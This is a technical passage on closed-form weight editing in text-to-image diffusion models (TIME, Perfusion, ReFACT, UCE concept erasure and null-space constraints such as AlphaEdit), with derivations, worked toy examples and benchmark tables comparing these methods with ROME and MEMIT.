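| Protection of other inputs | Key covariance from Wikipedia text | The same covariance, multiplied by $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ times the identity matrix |

Copying the memory value removes the slowest step, but the generator must already be able to draw the new version when prompted. Across the test edits, TIME's success had a correlation of 0.73 with how well the unedited model drew the requested attribute.

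ROME searches for a memory value by checking the model's final answer, with an extra penalty that keeps the model's description of the subject stable. TIME does not check the effects of its edit beyond the two matrices, so if the model's blue roses have some other unwanted feature, the edit copies that too.

TIME can edit all of the U-Net's cross-attention layers in parallel, because they all receive the same text embeddings, which the edit leaves unchanged. MEMIT has to edit its layers in order, because a change in one layer alters the memory keys in the next.

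The loss of the key covariance matters most for interference. In the toy memory from the earlier sections, the old matrix is the identity, and the edit should make the memory key $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, TIME's update is

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.67 & 0.67 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

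The edit raises the output by 1.33, which is 67% of the intended 2, and spreads the change evenly over both input directions. The output for the stored memory key $(2,0)$ rises by 1.33 and the output for $(0,1)$ by 0.67, a total squared change of 2.22. A MEMIT update scaled to reach the same 67% would change the second direction, which the stored memory keys use less, four times as much as the first, for a total squared change of 1.42.

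Gandikota and colleagues interpret $\lambda I$ as approximating the covariance of all the concepts the generator has learned. This would be accurate if ordinary text embeddings were spread equally in every direction. They point out that the penalty protects all inputs equally, so an edit that makes doctors female may also affect teachers.

### How well TIME works

Orgad and colleagues built TIMED, a test set of 147 edits, each with five prompts that should change and five that should not. For example, if an edit turns "a dog" into "a green dog", a puppy and a chihuahua should also become green, while a cat, a fox and a wolf should keep their colours. They dropped 43 edits because unedited Stable Diffusion could not reliably draw the new version even when the prompt asked for it, so the scores cover only the remaining 104.

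The second column of the table gives the unedited model's scores when the prompts name the new attribute explicitly. The specificity score is the same in the first two columns because both use the ordinary prompts about neighbouring concepts.

| | Unedited model | Unedited model, attribute in the prompt | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 94.7% | 69.0% |
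| Specificity | 90.1% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| FID | 12.67 | 12.67 | 12.10 |
| CLIP score | 31.24 | 31.24 | 30.88 |

Most edits worked on their own prompt, and more than two-thirds of the images for related prompts also showed the change. But specificity fell by 22 points. ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL fell by only 2.7 points, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

FID did not reflect this damage. Orgad and colleagues computed it on about 289 images from each of the 104 edited models, using random COCO captions, few of which would be about the edited concept or its neighbours.

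The scores also depend on the classifier. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test with a larger CLIP model, TIME scored 64.1% on generality and 76.0% on specificity. The unedited model also scored higher on specificity with this classifier, so TIME still lowered specificity by about 20 points.

The weight $\lambda$ offers only limited control over the damage. On a small validation set of eight edits, the scores were:

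| $\lambda$ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 barely changed either score, and specificity rose clearly only once generality had fallen by half. The algebra suggests why. For a single source embedding $c$, the update makes a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\|c\|^2 + \lambda)$ of the wanted change, so if $\|c\|^2$ is in the hundreds or more, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 hardly weakens the edit. Raising $\lambda$ shortens the update for that embedding without changing its direction, so it cannot steer the edit away from neighbouring concepts.

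Orgad and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.1$ for the main test, but they recommend tuning it for each edit, as they did when using TIME to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of a profession. They also included three variants of each prompt, such as "a photo of a pack of roses", when solving for the new weights, much as ROME adds random prefixes to a subject's name. The variants raised generality from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered specificity from 67.8% to 65.4%.

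Fine-tuning the text encoder to produce the same attention keys and values took ten minutes per edit and gave a worse trade-off between generality and specificity than TIME. At some settings its generality was higher than TIME's, reaching 73.9%, but its specificity was then below 36%. Its best harmonic mean of the two scores was 52%, compared with 67% for TIME on the same validation set. Many of the images generated after fine-tuning were incoherent.

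TIME can make several edits in one solve by adding up their terms. With 82 edits at once and $\lambda = 1000$, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity was only 47%, so more than half of the images for neighbouring prompts showed an unrequested attribute.

### Perfusion: locking the attention keys

In May 2023, Tewel, Gal and colleagues returned to ROME's formula, including its covariance, in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*. Their method, Perfusion, teaches Stable Diffusion a new object, such as a particular teddy bear, from a handful of photographs. The user then refers to the object in prompts by a new word.

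Earlier personalisation methods often overfit. Textual Inversion learns only a new word embedding, and DreamBooth fine-tunes the whole U-Net. Tewel and colleagues examined the attention weights for a dog learned with Textual Inversion and found that the new word drew attention across the whole picture instead of only where the dog was, which left the rest of the prompt with little influence.

They explain this by the different jobs of the two projections. The attention keys determine the attention weights, and so where in the picture each word has an effect, while the attention values determine what appears there. A model that learns new attention keys from a few photographs tends to learn their layout too. Perfusion therefore locks the attention key of the new object to that of a broader category, which the user chooses. Whenever the text embedding contains the teddy bear, $W_K$ returns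 the attention key for "teddy". This lets the new object take on the poses and settings that the model has already learned for teddy bears in general.

Perfusion learns only the embedding of the new word and a separate value vector for each cross-attention layer. The layers work at different resolutions, so together these vectors can describe the object in more detail than a single word embedding can.

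Editing the projection matrix changes the output for any embedding that contains part of the memory key. This includes the embeddings of other words in the prompt, because the text encoder has already mixed the object into them. A simpler method that replaced the attention key and attention value only at the new word's position would leave the output for those other words unchanged.

How much of the memory key an embedding contains follows from ROME's formula. For a text embedding $c$, the edited matrix returns

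$$\hat W c = W(c - a\,k_*) + a\,v_*, \qquad a = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} c}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $a$ is the share of the memory key $k_*$ in $c$, measured with the key covariance $C$. The matrix maps the rest of the embedding as before and adds the new memory value in proportion to $a$. Tewel and colleagues computed $C$ from 100,000 image captions and set $k_*$ to a running average of the new word's text embedding during training.

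Plain ROME produced corrupted images on this task. It finds the memory value by changing the output at one token, and only afterwards edits the matrix, which also alters the outputs for the other tokens. Perfusion avoids this problem by using the edited formula throughout training, so it learns the memory value with those side effects present.

The other failure appeared when Tewel and colleagues added the updates for several objects to one matrix. Pictures then had visible defects, even when the prompt mentioned only one of the objects. They suspected that embeddings related to one object partly matched the memory keys of the others. Perfusion suppresses such partial matches with a gate, a function that stays near zero for small $a$ and rises steeply towards one:

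$$\hat W c = W(c - a\,k_*) + g\!\left(\frac{a - \beta}{\tau}\right) v_*, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

During training, $\beta$ is 0.75 and $\tau$ is 0.1, so an embedding with $a = 1$ receives 92% of the new memory value, one with $a = 0.8$ receives 62%, and one with $a = 0.4$ receives 3%.

The last two figures are the shares for the stored keys $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ in the toy memory. The ungated ROME edit caused a total squared change of 3.2 there, and the gate reduces it to 1.41. Some change remains because the gate applies only to the new value, and the formula still removes the old output in proportion to $a$. The output for $(2,0)$ becomes $(1.69, -0.37)$.

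The gate also makes the edited layer nonlinear, so software that runs the model has to compute the gate in every edited layer. A ROME or TIME edit only changes the weights. The user can adjust $\beta$ after training, and lowering it makes pictures look more like the photographs but follow the prompt less closely.

### What key locking achieved

Tewel and colleagues compared Perfusion with DreamBooth and with the fine-tuning method of Kumari and colleagues, using 11 objects with 24 prompts each. Raters ranked the three methods by how well the pictures showed the object as the prompt described it. On a scale where 3 is best, Perfusion averaged 2.18, slightly ahead of the method of Kumari and colleagues at 2.06, and DreamBooth averaged 1.75. Raters judged Perfusion's pictures about as realistic as those of the unedited model (1.885 against 1.894 out of 3).

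Perfusion needs about 100 kilobytes of storage per object, compared with nearly 100 megabytes for the method of Kumari and colleagues and several gigabytes for DreamBooth. Training Perfusion takes about four minutes on one graphics card.

Tewel and colleagues tested the lock on the attention keys by training a version that learned the keys as well. Its pictures matched the training photographs more closely and the prompts less closely, which supports their explanation of overfitting.

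TIME gives weaker evidence on the same question, again from only eight edits. When Orgad and colleagues edited only $W_V$, generality was 59.8% and specificity 69.4%, compared with 67.8% and 65.4% when they also edited $W_K$. Most of the effect therefore came from the attention values, and editing the keys too spread the edit further, to both related and unrelated prompts.

"Where" and "what" are not cleanly separated, however. When Tewel and colleagues locked a pot to the category "shoe", the pot took on the outline of a shoe, and a cat locked to "lamp" lit up. A toy cat locked to "toy" became more childlike with longer training. They expected something like this, because the attention values affect the image features, which supply the queries at the next denoising step. Those queries have to match the locked key, so training pushes the values towards the features of the category.

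### ReFACT: editing the text encoder instead

The edit closest to ROME, ReFACT by Arad and colleagues, appeared in June 2023. It changes one feed-forward block in CLIP's text encoder, which is built much like GPT-2, and leaves the U-Net unchanged. It uses ROME's exact solve and a covariance from Wikipedia text, and the memory key again comes from the subject's last token, averaged over several prompts. ROME's search for the memory value did not work well here because the encoder produces a vector, not a next word. ReFACT instead searches for a value that brings the encoder's summary of, for example, "The Prince of Wales" close to its summary of "Prince William" and away from its summaries of "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions. Arad and colleagues chose the block by trying each one on a validation set, and the scores differed little between blocks. On TIME's own test set, ReFACT reached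 98.2% efficacy, 88.0% generality and 79.2% specificity, compared with 83.2%, 64.1% and 76.0% for TIME. On a new set of edits to people's roles and the look of objects, ReFACT's specificity was 95.4% and TIME's 75.4%, though TIME is poorly suited to that set because the two prompts often share no words. After 90 edits in a row, ReFACT's scores had fallen only slightly. An edit takes up to two minutes, and edits to a person's face tend to go wrong. Adding glasses to a celebrity, for example, can change the whole face, which TIME preserves better.

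### The people behind the methods

Much of the similarity between these methods comes from shared authors. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote ROME, MEMIT, TIME, ReFACT and UCE. Hadas Orgad co-wrote the last three, which edit image generators, and David Bau co-wrote ROME, MEMIT, UCE and the 2020 paper on GANs. Jun-Yan Zhu, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, worked on the merging method of Kumari and colleagues. Perfusion came from a separate group at NVIDIA, whose four members did not work on ROME or MEMIT.

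Orgad, Belinkov and Bau all worked on UCE, which appeared later in 2023. UCE kept TIME's copied memory values but replaced the identity matrix with a list of concepts to protect.

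## Erasure as a change of association: Unified Concept Editing, 2023 to 2024

Gandikota and colleagues released UCE in August 2023. They handle the removal of a concept as the same kind of edit that turns roses blue. To erase the style of Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion in January 2023, they give the text embedding of the name a new memory value. That value is the old matrix's output for the anchor concept "art":

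$$v^* = W_{old}\,c_{art}$$

The edit changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$ and takes less than a minute. With other target values, the same formula also reduces nudity and balances gender or race in generated images of people in a given profession.

TIME pairs every token of the source prompt with a token of the destination prompt. UCE pairs only the last token of the concept's name with the last token of the anchor, so each concept has one memory key, at the same position as in ROME. The tokens after the name get no new target, although the text encoder has mixed some information about the name into them.

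### The objective and its solution

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes closed-form erasure methods as minimising $\|Wc_{erase} - W_{old}c_{target}\|^2$ plus a penalty for other changes. Without the penalty, the problem has infinitely many solutions, because one concept fixes what $W$ does in only one input direction. The methods differ mainly in how they determine what $W$ does in the other directions.

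UCE settles them with a list. The set $E$ contains the concepts to edit, and the preservation set $P$ contains concepts whose outputs should stay the same:

$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|Wc_j - W_{old}c_j\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting terms gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T\Big) = \sum_{i \in E} v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{old}\,c_jc_j^T$$

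and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives $W$.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in $E$ and $P$ together span the whole input space. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion a text embedding has 768 numbers, so an edit that erases one artist and protects 100 others would leave at least 667 directions uncovered. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 more inputs to the preservation set, the canonical directions $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which has a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. The outer products $e_je_j^T$ add up to the identity matrix. If each has weight $\lambda$, the matrix to invert becomes

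$$A = \sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T + \lambda I$$

which has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$, however short the list.

The product $We_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, so protecting all the canonical directions is the same as adding the penalty $\lambda\|W - W_{old}\|_F^2$ on any change in the weights. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents UCE's loss with a third term of this kind, which helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists.

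Subtracting $W_{old}$ from the solution gives the update:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in E}(v_i^* - W_{old}c_i)\,c_i^TA^{-1}$$

In the toy memory from the earlier sections, the old matrix returns its input unchanged, and the edit should make $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$. Suppose the preservation set contains the stored memory key $(2,0)$ and the canonical directions have weight 1. The update is

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.18 & 0.91 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

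The output for $(2,0)$ changes by 0.36, against 1.33 under TIME. The table compares other choices of what to protect.

| Protected inputs | Change at $(1,1)$, wanted: 2 | Change at $(2,0)$ | Change at $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical directions with weight 1 (TIME) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| $(2,0)$, and canonical directions with weight 1 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| $(2,0)$, and canonical directions with weight 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
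| $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, no canonical directions | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Listing $(2,0)$ shifts much of the change to $(0,1)$, which is not on the list. With a small weight on the canonical directions, the edit is almost complete and the output for the listed input barely changes, but the output for the unlisted input changes by the full amount. Kim and Qi say an advantage of closed-form methods is that they need little tuning, but the result still depends a good deal on $\lambda$ and on which inputs are listed.

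Listed inputs usually move a little too. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a lower bound on how much. The reason is visible in the update for a single edited concept $c$, which changes the output for any input $x$ by the residual times the number $c^TA^{-1}x$. A protected input $p$ therefore moves by a fixed share of the change at $c$:

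$$\frac{\|\Delta p\|}{\|\Delta c\|} = \frac{|c^TA^{-1}p|}{c^TA^{-1}c}$$

In the second row of the table, this share is one-third. It grows with the overlap between the protected and erased concepts, so the artists most like the erased one are the hardest to protect. Zhang and colleagues report such visible damage after erasing objects and styles, and propose confining the change to a null space of the protected embeddings.

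### Choosing the anchor

For one erased concept, the update is the residual $r = W_{old}(c^* - c)$ times the row $c^TA^{-1}$, so it shifts every other concept's output by some multiple of $r$. The anchor $c^*$ appears only in $r$. Replacing "art" with another anchor therefore changes the direction and size of these shifts, but not the multiples. Interference grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor's output and the erased concept's output.

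For artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues suggest replacing the style with either "art" or an empty prompt. Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the generator, also maps a concept to a substitute. *EMMA* (2025) gives the example of "cat" mapped to "animal", and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) gives "weapon" mapped to "tool". *M-ErasureBench* separates methods of this type from anchor-free ones, which push the model away from a concept without naming a substitute. The distinction is not sharp. *M-ErasureBench* describes ESD, an earlier fine-tuning method from Gandikota's group, as using negative guidance, while *EMMA* describes it as mapping the concept to a blank prompt.

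Zhang and colleagues compute the anchor instead of picking a word. They take several safe concepts, put their embeddings side by side in a matrix $S$, and project the erased concept onto the space that these embeddings span:

$$c^* = S(S^TS)^+S^Tc$$

The anchor is the projection of $c$ onto the span of the safe concepts, the point in that span closest to $c$. Adding safe concepts moves the anchor closer to $c$ and makes the update smaller, which reduces the damage to everything else. But if the safe concepts spanned the whole embedding space, the projection would return $c$ itself, and the edit would erase nothing.

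### Does UCE generalise TIME and MEMIT?

Gandikota and colleagues claim that their formula contains both earlier methods as special cases. The claim about TIME is easy to check. If $P$ contains only the canonical directions with weight $\lambda$, the solution becomes

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^*c_i^T + \lambda W_{old}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

This is the same as TIME's solution, term for term, except that TIME also edits the tokens before and after the relevant one. (The paper describes scaling the canonical directions by $\lambda$, but the factor should be $\sqrt{\lambda}$ so that their outer products add up to $\lambda I$.)

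For MEMIT, put the edited embeddings side by side as $C_E$ and their targets as $V_E$, and likewise put the protected embeddings in $C_P$ and their old outputs in $V_P = W_{old}C_P$. With $W = W_{old} + \Delta$, the normal equations are

$$(W_{old} + \Delta)(C_EC_E^T + C_PC_P^T) = V_EC_E^T + V_PC_P^T$$

Subtracting $W_{old}C_PC_P^T = V_PC_P^T$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta = (V_E - W_{old}C_E)\,C_E^T\,(C_PC_P^T + C_EC_E^T)^{-1}$$

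which is MEMIT's update with $C_PC_P^T$ as the key covariance $C_0$. The last row of the toy table illustrates this, since listing both stored memory keys gives exactly the MEMIT update from the earlier section.

So the reduction holds only for MEMIT's one-layer formula. MEMIT also optimises its targets and spreads the change over several layers, whereas UCE copies its targets from the anchor and makes the whole change in every cross-attention layer at once.

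Calling UCE's formula a generalisation of MEMIT's is a little generous, because each covers the other. The $C_0$ in MEMIT's formula can be any key covariance, including one built from a list of artists plus $\lambda I$. In practice, MEMIT computes $C_0$ from Wikipedia text, while UCE builds it from concepts the user names, which is more useful when an edit must preserve a known group of artists.

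### The formula does not need a memory

The subtraction step uses the equation $W_{old}C_PC_P^T = V_PC_P^T$, which follows directly from the definition $V_P = W_{old}C_P$ and so holds for any preservation list and any $W_{old}$. Gandikota and colleagues justify it with an assumption they don't need, that the list contains most of the concepts the model knows and $W_{old}$ is therefore the best least-squares fit to it.

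The corresponding step in MEMIT's derivation is an assumption about the model, because the old memory values there are whatever training stored in the layer.

Writing UCE's objective in terms of the change $\Delta$, as *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) does, shows what the solve achieves. With residuals $r_i = v_i^* - W_{old}c_i$, it is

$$\min_\Delta \sum_{i \in E}\|\Delta c_i - r_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|\Delta c_j\|^2$$

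The sum over $P$ is the total squared change in the protected outputs. Among all matrices with the same error on the edited concepts, UCE's solution therefore changes the protected outputs least, since a matrix that changed them less would bring the objective below its minimum. The objective contains only a matrix and two lists of inputs, with no stored pairs.

As with TIME, the whole edit also amounts to multiplying the text embeddings by a matrix before the U-Net receives them. Because each target for erasure is an old output, $W = W_{old}M$ with

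$$M = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T + \lambda I\Big)A^{-1}$$

$M$ is the same for every layer and depends only on the text encoder, the two lists and $\lambda$. After a single erasure it generally has an inverse, so someone who knows the lists and $\lambda$ could recover the original weights by multiplying by $M^{-1}$.

A successful edit is not in itself evidence that the cross-attention matrices store the erased concept, because all the text that reaches the U-Net passes through $W_K$ and $W_V$. Suppose the U-Net's other weights stored everything about how a French horn looks, and the projections only passed on a signal that calls it up. UCE would erase French horns equally well, because it would replace that signal with another.

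ROME's update can also be derived without treating the weights as a memory, as Gupta and colleagues showed by minimizing the change in outputs. But Meng and colleagues had separate evidence for the memory view from causal tracing, which linked the feed-forward blocks to recall before anyone edited them. ROME worked best in the layers that tracing had identified, although Hase and colleagues later found that this match doesn't hold for individual facts.

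The UCE paper contains no such experiments. It adopts TIME's choice of matrices, which Orgad and colleagues justified by the architecture rather than a causal test. Its closest comparison of edit locations is with ESD-u, a version of ESD that trains the U-Net's other weights and leaves cross-attention alone. ESD-u differs from UCE in both method and location, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A test closer to causal tracing would replace the artist's name in the prompt with something neutral, restore the original attention values in one layer at a time, and check whether the style comes back.

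### Erasing objects

To test the formula on objects, Gandikota and colleagues erased each of the ten Imagenette classes (a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection) from Stable Diffusion, one class per edited model. The table shows the share of images the classifier recognised for the erased class and the other nine.

| Erased class | Unedited model: erased | Unedited model: others | UCE: erased | UCE: others | ESD-u: erased | ESD-u: others |
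|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 75.8% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 76.0% | 1.4% | 77.4% | 23.8% | 65.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 78.7% | 10.4% | 51.5% |
| Church | 73.8% | 78.7% | 8.4% | 80.2% | 54.2% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 79.8% | 12.6% | 63.2% |

UCE removed every class except garbage trucks more thoroughly than ESD-u did. On average, UCE did not harm the other classes, while ESD-u lowered their accuracy by 15 points. When ESD-u erased churches, the crosses and tinted windows disappeared but the buildings remained. Erasing all ten classes in one solve with UCE lowered their accuracy to 4.0%, and the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02.

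These numbers are strong for the Stable Diffusion of 2023, but they don't measure the effect of the preservation set. Gandikota and colleagues left it out to see how much an edit disturbs concepts that aren't listed for preservation. $P$ contained only the canonical directions, so the solve was the same as TIME's, and the good result comes from that solve and the choice of target.

The other nine classes are also easy to leave unchanged, because a French horn has little in common with a church or a fish. TIME's own test used close neighbours, such as cats after an edit to dogs, and specificity fell by 22 points. Imagenette has only one dog breed, the English springer, so it can't be used to check for the same problem between breeds.

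The paper's experiments on professions give some direct evidence that a preservation set helps. Adding a preservation term to TIME lowered the average gender imbalance from 0.44 to 0.31, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women.

### Erasing artists by the hundred

The artist experiments do use a preservation set. Gandikota and colleagues erased $n$ of 1,000 artists and protected the other $1000 - n$. They then compared images from the edited and unedited models for COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes.

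| Artists erased | Artists protected | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the images match their captions about as well as before, and FID hardly changes. LPIPS rises steadily from the start, so the edited model produces noticeably different images of similar quality. The model breaks down somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists. At 500, FID is five times that of the unedited model, and the images no longer match captions unrelated to art.

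The protected list shrinks as the erased list grows, so the table can't show how much of the damage comes from each change. The table also measures only damage, and Gandikota and colleagues rely on example pictures to judge whether the styles were gone.

Their explanation is that the generator needs a critical mass of artists, and that erasing too many impairs the visual knowledge it gained in training. Linear algebra may provide a simpler explanation. If an edit maps the embeddings of $n$ names to exactly the same output, the edited matrix maps the difference between any two of those embeddings to zero. With 500 linearly independent names, that removes 499 of the 768 input directions, and an ordinary caption loses whatever part of its embedding lies in them. The actual edit is a compromise and loses less, especially in directions where the names hardly differ. Still, mapping too many different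 inputs to the same output would cause the damage even if the matrices held no knowledge of art.

The 500 protected artists can't prevent this. With the 500 erased artists, there are 1,000 target outputs, and a matrix with 768 inputs generally can't match that many exactly.

In another experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten random artists, protected between 0 and 1,500 others, and looked at 100 further artists who were on neither list. With at least 500 protected, the pictures for these 100 hardly changed. The preservation list therefore also helps artists who are not on it, unlike in the toy example, where the edit damaged the output for $(0,1)$ because it was not listed. Because the projection is linear, protecting a set of embeddings also protects the output of any combination of them, and several hundred names probably span most of what artists' names have in common.

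With some artists protected, UCE disturbed artists who were neither erased nor protected less than the fine-tuning methods ESD, Concept Ablation and SDD did, and the gap widened as more artists were erased. However, the fine-tuning methods were at a disadvantage because Gandikota and colleagues limited them to at most 1,000 training steps in total, since longer training damaged the model. When erasing 100 artists, that is about ten steps per artist.

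*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a layer of the generator instead of using closed-form erasure. It argues that weak edits leave traces of the concept, strong edits lower image quality, and repeated edits add up to distorted behaviour. The accumulation is avoidable in principle, because the running key covariance that Liu and colleagues studied in language models makes successive edits match a single batch, as long as the memory keys and targets stay fixed and each layer has its own objective. UCE meets these conditions, unlike the full MEMIT algorithm, because an edit to $W_K$ or $W_V$ never changes the text embeddings, and the targets can always come from the original weights. A provider that stores those weights and the running matrix $A$ can therefore erase artists one by one and end up with the same model as if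 all the requests had arrived together, though that model would still break down after a few hundred artists.

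## Protecting everything else: the same repairs in both fields, 2024 to 2026

MEMIT and UCE protect old outputs by penalising changes to them, which reduces the changes but doesn't prevent them. In the toy memory from the earlier sections, the edit that makes $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$ also moves the output for the protected input $(2,0)$, by 0.44 under MEMIT and 0.36 under UCE. From 2024, researchers in both fields replaced the penalty with a hard constraint that limits an edit to input directions that the preserved inputs don't use.

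*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), first posted in October 2024, brought the constraint to language models. *SPEED* (2025), which cites AlphaEdit, applied it to image generators five months later. Houcheng Jiang co-wrote both papers. Both also cite a 2021 method from continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks. That method projects each training step onto the null space of the key covariance from earlier tasks.

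### Projecting, then solving

Let $K_0$ hold the memory keys to preserve, and let $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$. A direction $u$ is unused if $u^Tk = 0$ for every preserved key $k$. This is equivalent to $C_0u = 0$, because $u^TC_0u = \|K_0^Tu\|^2$. The unused directions are therefore spanned by the eigenvectors of $C_0$ with eigenvalue zero. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of these eigenvectors, the matrix $P = UU^T$ removes from any vector the part in the span of the preserved keys, so $PK_0 = 0$.

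AlphaEdit replaces the update $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$. Since $\Delta PK_0 = 0$ for any $\Delta$, the preservation term in MEMIT's objective disappears. With new memory keys $K_1$ and residuals $R$, the remaining problem is

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta PK_1 - R\|^2 + \alpha\|\Delta P\|_F^2$$

where $\alpha$ keeps the weights from growing too large. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^TP\,\big(PK_1K_1^TP + \alpha I\big)^{-1}$$

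This is TIME's formula, with the projected keys $PK_1$ in place of the original keys. AlphaEdit adds the memory keys of earlier edits to $K_1K_1^T$ inside the inverse, so only a penalty protects those edits, while the hard constraint protects the knowledge from pretraining.

For a single edit with a very small $\alpha$, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk)^T}{\|Pk\|^2}$$

In the toy memory, protecting $(2,0)$ leaves only the second direction, so $Pk = (0,1)$. The residual is $(2,0)$, and the update is

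$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Method | Protected inputs | Change at $(1,1)$, wanted: 2 | Change at $(2,0)$ | Change at $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| MEMIT | $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| UCE, canonical directions with weight 1 | $(2,0)$ | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Null-space update | $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Null-space update | $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

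The null-space update makes the full edit and leaves the protected output unchanged, but it changes the output for the unlisted input $(0,1)$ more than any earlier method. If the preserved inputs span the whole space, as in the last row, no direction is left for the update, so no edit is possible.

Problems start before that point because the weights grow as $1/\|Pk\|$. An edit at $(1, 0.1)$ with the same residual would need a weight of 20 and would change the output for $(0,1)$ by 20. Editing concepts that closely resemble the protected ones therefore takes the largest weights and can change unprotected outputs the most.

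The null-space constraint differs less from UCE than it seems. As the weight $\lambda$ on UCE's canonical directions shrinks, the inverse $(C_0 + \lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $P/\lambda$. For a single edit, UCE's update then approaches the null-space update, provided that the edited input is not a linear combination of the protected ones. In the toy memory, UCE's changes with $\lambda = 0.01$ are within about 0.02 of the null-space ones. The two methods differ more when the edited and protected inputs are linearly dependent, because UCE compromises between them while the projection gives the protected inputs priority.

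### When there is no null space

AlphaEdit requires the key covariance to be singular, whereas ROME inverts it. Activations from ordinary text normally span every direction, at least weakly, so none of the covariance's eigenvalues is exactly zero.

AlphaEdit treats every eigenvector whose eigenvalue falls below a small threshold as part of the null space, so protection is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the equivalent truncation in image generators, the output for a preserved input moves by at most the size of the update times the largest singular value that the truncation ignores. (Singular values of $K_0$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C_0$.) A higher threshold leaves more room for edits and gives less protection, so the threshold plays much the same role as $\lambda$ in MEMIT.

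Fang and colleagues report that the projection improves existing editing methods by 36.7% on average, on models including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, and takes one extra line of code. Results from other groups are more mixed. *μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for edits whose target is a passage instead of a single word, and takes its MEMIT and AlphaEdit figures from an earlier paper. On one test set with Llama-3-8B, word overlap with the target text was 26.6 for AlphaEdit and 30.5 for MEMIT. With Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit did better, at 42.8 against 38.0.

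Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, tested commonsense edits to a small Llama model, such as teaching it that a household uses its butter knife to tighten screws. After 50 consecutive edits, AlphaEdit scored 0.93 on the edits and MEMIT 0.90. On questions about other objects, which the null space is supposed to protect, they scored 0.87 and 0.86, a difference within the reported error. Fifty edits may be too few to show a difference, since MEMIT usually has problems only after hundreds. Reddy and Kuo also tried up to 200 edits. They write in the abstract that AlphaEdit stayed ahead, but in the results section that it handled accumulating edits less well than the other methods.

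### The same constraint in cross-attention

In an image generator, with the erased embeddings in $C_E$ and their anchors in $C_*$, the null-space update for $W_K$ or $W_V$ is

$$\Delta P = W_{old}(C_* - C_E)\,C_E^TP\,\big(PC_EC_E^TP + \alpha I\big)^{-1}$$

where $P$ now comes from the embeddings of the concepts to preserve.

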